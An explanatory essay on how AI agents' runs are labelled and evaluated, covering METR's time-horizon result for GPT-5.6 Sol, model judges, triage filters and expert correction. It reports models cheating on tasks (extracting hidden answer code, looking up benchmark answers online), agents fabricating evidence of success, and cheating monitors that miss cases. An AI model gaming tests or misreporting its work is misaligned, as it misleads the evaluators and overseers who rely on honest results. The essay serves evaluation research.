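METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that a result can depend heavily on what a label means. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the model is expected to complete half the time. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

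| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule has such a large effect because METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve that predicts success from task length, then finding where the curve crosses 50%. A capable model solves most short tasks, so the long ones largely determine that point. If METR counts runs with cheating on long tasks as successes, the crossing moves far beyond 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Excluding those runs leaves several informative long tasks with no data.

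METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Even its usual rule could underestimate the model, because the model might have been able to solve honestly the tasks it cheated on. Months earlier, one of the main contributors to METR's time-horizon work had warned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

METR has people read only some of the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check these and decide their scores. If a run with cheating isn't flagged, it can count as an ordinary success.

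In an earlier test on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two searches for cheating found five cases between them. A model that monitored the runs missed one of the five, and a search for unusually high scores missed two. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the monitor as crude and says the true amount of cheating may be significantly higher. METR's current search may well be better, but on a long task with only six runs, one missed case could still affect the result.

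More readers wouldn't settle which of the three time horizons to use. They could all agree that the model had extracted the answer and still draw different conclusions about its abilities. Tasks that are harder to exploit would help more.

### Why do labelled sets go out of date?

A label remains true of the run it describes, but people usually want to know about the agents they use now, which may succeed more often or make different mistakes. Lù and colleagues' runs come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many of Zhang and colleagues' agents used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced these models.

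Ma and colleagues gave five models the same 200 escape-room-style tasks to see how much their mistakes differed. GPT-5.4 performed more actions correctly overall than the older GPT-4.1 (82.2% against 78.3%), but was worse at planning which puzzle to solve next (65.6% against 70.9%). DeepSeek-R1 made no planning mistakes, but it read clues correctly only 46.2% of the time, while the other four models did so more than 97% of the time. If a model judge were tested only on DeepSeek-R1's runs, which contain many misread clues and no planning mistakes, its score would be weak evidence of how well it could judge GPT-5.4.

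The usefulness of outcome labels can also vary between models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7.7% of failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, compared with 30.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Labels that recorded only whether the agents solved each puzzle would miss about four times as large a share of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes. Ma and colleagues built these tasks to argue for benchmarks that researchers can easily renew, and escape rooms are unlike most office work. The results are still good evidence that newer or stronger models make different mistakes, not just fewer.

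Evaluators can struggle to keep up with new models even when software does most of the scoring. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, including human review of flagged runs. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

A single large set is less useful than its margin of error suggests, because the agent may change after the runs are labelled. Suppose a company can afford to label 1,200 runs a year. If it labels them all in January, its margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, but by autumn it may be using a different agent. If it labels 300 each quarter, each set has a margin of 5.7 points. When a new model can change the success rate by 10 points or more, the smaller, more recent sets will usually be more useful.

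## How far can software reduce the hours that experts must spend?

A project that labels new runs every quarter must pay people to read them each time, so it has good reason to use software for some of the reading. A model can draft labels for people to check, or label runs by itself. Designers can also build tasks whose correct steps they know in advance, and a filter can pick out the runs that most need an expert.

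### Does a shared draft inflate agreement?

Labelling every command-line run entirely by hand would have been too expensive for *Failure as a Process*, so its annotators started from labels and evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted. Two of the four annotators independently reviewed each of the 1,184 failed runs, reading the whole run, checking the evidence and deciding every label themselves.

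They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 for the cause of the failure, chosen from nine types, and about 0.94 for the step where the decisive error happened. The students in *LongRCA Bench*, who had no draft of the cause, picked the same step only 40.3% of the time. The draft may explain only some of the gap, because the students labeled different runs and the 0.94 is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

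A draft could raise agreement between two people even if neither reads more carefully. Suppose that, without a draft, they would choose the same step in 40% of runs, and each would match the model's choice in 40% of runs. If both are then shown the model's draft, and each independently accepts it without question in half the runs, both accept it in a quarter of the runs and therefore agree. In the rest, they still agree 40% of the time, so their overall agreement rises to 55% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4).

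A reviewer could miss the real error in one of the failed runs. At step 2, the agent tried to move into a project's repository. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a website in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the problem came at step 23, when the computer reported that the folder was not a repository. If a draft label named step 23 as the error and quoted this message, a reviewer who checked only the quotation would find it accurate and approve the wrong label.

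The annotators were supposed to read everything, so they may well have caught such mistakes. But *Failure as a Process* has no comparison group that worked without the draft, and it doesn't report how often people changed the model's labels. Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed some verdicts after seeing a verifier's, but many changes probably corrected real oversights. A project could measure the draft's effect by withholding it for a random tenth of runs and comparing agreement with and without it.

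The labelling tool that Huang and colleagues built asks a model the same questions as the person and records who produced each answer, so a project could also easily count how many of the model's drafts people edited. The model takes three to five seconds per run and costs a fraction of a cent per call. Two models gave the same answer to about 20 of 22 questions, but this doesn't show that either would agree with a person.

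Since drafts cost almost nothing, checking accounts for nearly all the expense. If each review took 20 minutes, as it did for the customer-service runs in *Counsel*, reviewing each of 1,184 runs twice would take about 790 hours. Reviewers could save more time by checking only what the draft proposes, but then they would rarely notice errors the draft missed.

### What does a $5 label get right?

Leaving people out altogether saves far more. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling 1,000 coding tasks costs about $100,000 by hand and $5.10 with its software. The labels apply to tasks, not agents' runs, and cover the two main questions that developers answered for SWE-bench Verified: whether the issue is clear and whether the tests would accept reasonable solutions. A language model answers each question three times, and the software takes the majority answer.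 For the question about tests, the model also receives the developers' patch and a summary of the project's code.

The paper doesn't explain the $100,000, but it estimates that labeling for SWE-bench Verified took 2,265 engineer hours. With three labels for each of 1,699 tasks, that is about 27 minutes per label, or 1,333 hours per 1,000 tasks. At $75 an hour, 1,333 hours would cost $100,000, which may be how the researchers arrived at the figure. The time estimate is plausible, because their team of seven spent 882 hours giving 840 tasks two labels each, or about 32 minutes per label.

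The price of the machine labels is less certain. The paper's limitations section gives $0.51 per task, a hundred times as much. Its cost table also assumes about 9,500 tokens of input per task, although the software typically sends 75,000 for the question about tests. Even at the higher price, $510 per 1,000 tasks, machine labels would cost only about half a percent as much as labels made by hand.

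On 110 tasks, the software matched the majority label from OpenAI's developers 87.3% of the time on clarity and 68.5% on tests. In a second check, members of the research team saw the software's labels and reasons for 48 tasks and decided whether they agreed. They accepted 93.5% of the labels on clarity but only 60% of those on tests, so they weren't approving everything they saw. They also reported that the written reasons helped them spot and correct mistakes quickly. Oliva and colleagues recommend that people review the labels for tests, which would bring back much of the work.

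Even the result for clarity may be weaker than it looks. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) tried the SPICE prompt for clarity on all 1,699 tasks and measured 66% accuracy. Their other figures imply that about 38% of the tasks were unclear and that the prompt found only a third of these. Software that called every task clear would have been right 62% of the time.

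Badertdinov and colleagues used only SPICE's prompt, so they didn't test the full software. They also counted a task as unclear if any of the three developers called it unclear, whereas Oliva and colleagues used the majority's judgment. Fewer tasks count as unclear under the majority rule, so always answering "clear" would score higher than 62%. The 87.3% should be compared with that baseline, not with the 50% of a coin toss.

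Some mismatches between the software's labels and the human labels arise because people disagree with one another too much for any labeller to match them consistently. Among OpenAI's developers, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only about 0.2 for clarity and 0.41 for tests. Oliva and colleagues' own team agreed somewhat more on clarity, with an alpha between 0.24 and 0.46, but no more on tests.

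### How well do model judges find faulty steps?

Labels for agents' runs are harder to automate when they have to name the faulty step. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, May 2026) compared model judges with the human labels in *TRAIL*. The table gives the share of reported errors that matched a human label in both location and type.

| Judge | Web research | Software repair |
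|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole run at once (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole run at once (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

A newer model did no better when it had to read the whole run at once, and 22.6% of the software-repair runs were too long for GPT-5.4 to read. The same model did much better when Madvil and colleagues had it judge each step separately and then assess the agent's overall behaviour.

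However, they work for Deepchecks, which developed the step-by-step method. The score also ignores errors that a judge misses. *TRAIL* has almost six errors per run, so a judge that correctly reported one obvious error in each run would score 100% while missing more than four fifths of the errors. But a judge loses points for reporting a real error that the annotators overlooked.

Automated judges can do better when they only have to classify a run as a success or failure. Their accuracy reached 90.9% on Wang and colleagues' phone runs, but none reached 70% precision on Lù and colleagues' older web runs.

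### Can designers know the right steps in advance?

Ma and colleagues avoid the need for a judge by building tasks from small problems with known answers. In their benchmark, MAADBench, a team of agents must leave an escape room by solving puzzles in the right order. Each puzzle takes several actions, such as finding the real clue, solving it, reading an instrument and applying the result.

One easy room contains two clues, two thermometers, and an irrelevant wall, table and rug. The real clue is two short programs, and the second needs the first one's result. The false clue includes a program that can't run because its brackets don't match. One thermometer reads 88°C. The other reads −218°C in a room described as comfortable, so the agents should ignore it.

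The software that creates the room has a record of which objects are real and what the programs return. The agents report each action in a fixed format, so the software can label the action by comparing it with the correct one. Ma and colleagues released 5,200 labelled runs, and they can produce more whenever a new model comes out. They estimate that the parts can form about 10³⁷ different tasks, so a particular room is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data.

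The same approach could cover part of the mileage task. A designer who wrote both memos would know that the rate should be 45 cents, and a script could check whether the agent used it and left the January report alone. But the script would cover the accountant's question about when the new rate starts only if the designer had thought of it. The project would need an accountant to build realistic bookkeeping tasks, though only once per task instead of once per run.

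Escape rooms also leave out much of what makes real runs hard to judge. Each action has a correct answer, whereas a shop's policy may not define "misuse" and analysts may value the same company differently. Escape rooms also have no customers who change their minds or colleagues who depend on files that the agent deletes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the narrower limitation that agents with a different organisation, memory or way of communicating may make other kinds of mistakes.

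Free labels are useful for testing software that looks for faulty steps. A common measure of such a detector, AUROC, is the chance that it rates a faulty step as more suspicious than a sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. Versions of Google's Gemma 4 model scored 0.54–0.60 without labelled examples. The best trained detector reached 0.88, but it learned from about 13,700 labelled steps. People would need about 1,900 hours to label that many at the pace of *TRAIL*, where 1,987 steps took 276 hours.

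### Which runs should the experts read?

In triage, a filter checks every run and sends the suspicious ones to experts. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 runs are bad, and the filter flags 150 runs, including 45 of the bad ones.

| | Bad runs | Sound runs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 845 | 850 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

At 30 minutes per run, the experts need 75 hours instead of 500. They find 90% of the bad runs, although 70% of the runs they read are sound. They miss the other five bad runs, which are probably the ones that look most like successes. In *Failure as a Process*, 26% of failed runs included fabricated evidence of success, which could easily mislead a filter.

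In practice, the company doesn't know how many of the 850 unflagged runs are bad. The experts found 45 bad runs among the 150 flagged ones, but they would have found the same 45 if there were 90 bad runs in total and the filter had caught only half. To estimate how many bad runs the filter missed, the experts have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

Reading 100 of the 850 unflagged runs would take the experts another 50 hours. If only five of the 850 are bad, they have about an even chance of finding none. If they find none, there could still plausibly be up to 24 bad runs among the unflagged ones, so the total would be between 45 and 69. To rule out more than ten bad unflagged runs, they would need to read about 220 without finding a bad one.

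Without a filter, the experts could use the same 250 readings on a random sample of all the runs. They would find only 12 or 13 of the bad runs and estimate the total number of bad runs at roughly 27 to 73. In this example, triage is better both for finding bad runs and for estimating their number.

A real filter may be much worse. *Failure as a Process* tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could detect failure while a run was still in progress. The model read the opening steps of 600 runs, half of which later failed, and judged whether the agent had already passed the point from which it never recovered. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it flagged at most 28.8% of the cases it should have. At that rate, it would catch about 14 of the company's 50 bad runs.

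Filtering is easier once a run has finished, because the filter can use the outcome. Including what the user wanted in the filter's input also helps. Claude caught 3% of failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement when it was given only the task's name, and 22% when it was given the main requirements.

Some collections are so large that a project almost has to filter them. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) collected 21,730 runs containing 2.5 billion tokens. One person reading 250 words per minute would need about 125,000 hours to read them all. The researchers used language models to help inspect the logs of four of their nine benchmarks, and found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found a data leak that invalidated the results of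 one agent setup.

A developer can act on discoveries like these without knowing how common they are, but can't tell from Kapoor and colleagues' examples how many similar cases the inspection missed.

### How can 100 expert labels correct 10,000?

If a project only needs a success rate, it doesn't have to find every mistake in the model's labels. It can estimate the average mistake from a random sample that experts also label:

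corrected rate = judge's rate on all runs + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 runs and passes 40% of them. Experts then label 100 of these at random without seeing the judge's verdicts. They reject 12 runs that the judge passed and pass 4 that it rejected. The judge therefore passed 8 more of the 100 runs than the experts did, so the corrected pass rate is 40% − 8%, or 32%.

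The margin of error is about 7.7 percentage points, compared with 9.1 with the 100 expert labels alone. This modest gain is about what 40 more expert labels would provide. If the judge had wrongly passed only 4 runs and wrongly rejected 1, the margin would be 4.3 points, about the same as with 440 expert labels and no judge. The correction removes the judge's bias on average even when the judge is poor, but it saves many expert hours only when the judge is good.

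The experts must choose runs at random and label them blind, because a sample of easy runs or copied verdicts would hide the judge's mistakes. The correction applies only to the total. In the first example, about 1,600 of the 10,000 labels are still wrong, and the correction doesn't identify which ones.

Comparing agents requires a separate human-labeled sample of runs for each. In Lù and colleagues' tests, the GPT-4o judge overestimated Llama 3.3's success rate by half a percentage point and Qwen2.5-VL's by 9.4 points, so the same correction would not have been accurate for both.

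### Do experts remain necessary?

All these methods depend on expert judgement at some stage. Oliva and colleagues based their prompt for clarity on developers' explanations for 20 tasks, then tested it against other developers' labels. Madvil and colleagues needed *TRAIL*'s annotators to test their judge. Software calibrated on expert labels will also tend to repeat the experts' mistakes, such as approving tests that demand an exact error message.

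Calibration should need far fewer labels than labelling every run, at least for common outcomes. Suppose a company has 2,000 runs from each of five agents, and an expert takes 30 minutes to read a run. Reading every run once would take 5,000 hours. Having two experts each read the same 100 runs per agent would take 500 hours in total and also show how often the experts disagree.

But the company has to repeat some of this work when it changes an agent, because an old calibration could be badly wrong for the new agent. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of one Gemma detector differed by almost 0.38 depending on which model had produced the runs.

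A small sample will also probably contain no rare faults, so the company would have to rely on a filter to find breaches. Experts would have to read the flagged runs and many of the others to learn how often the filter fails. Planted breaches could reduce that reading, but someone who knows the field would have to make them realistic.
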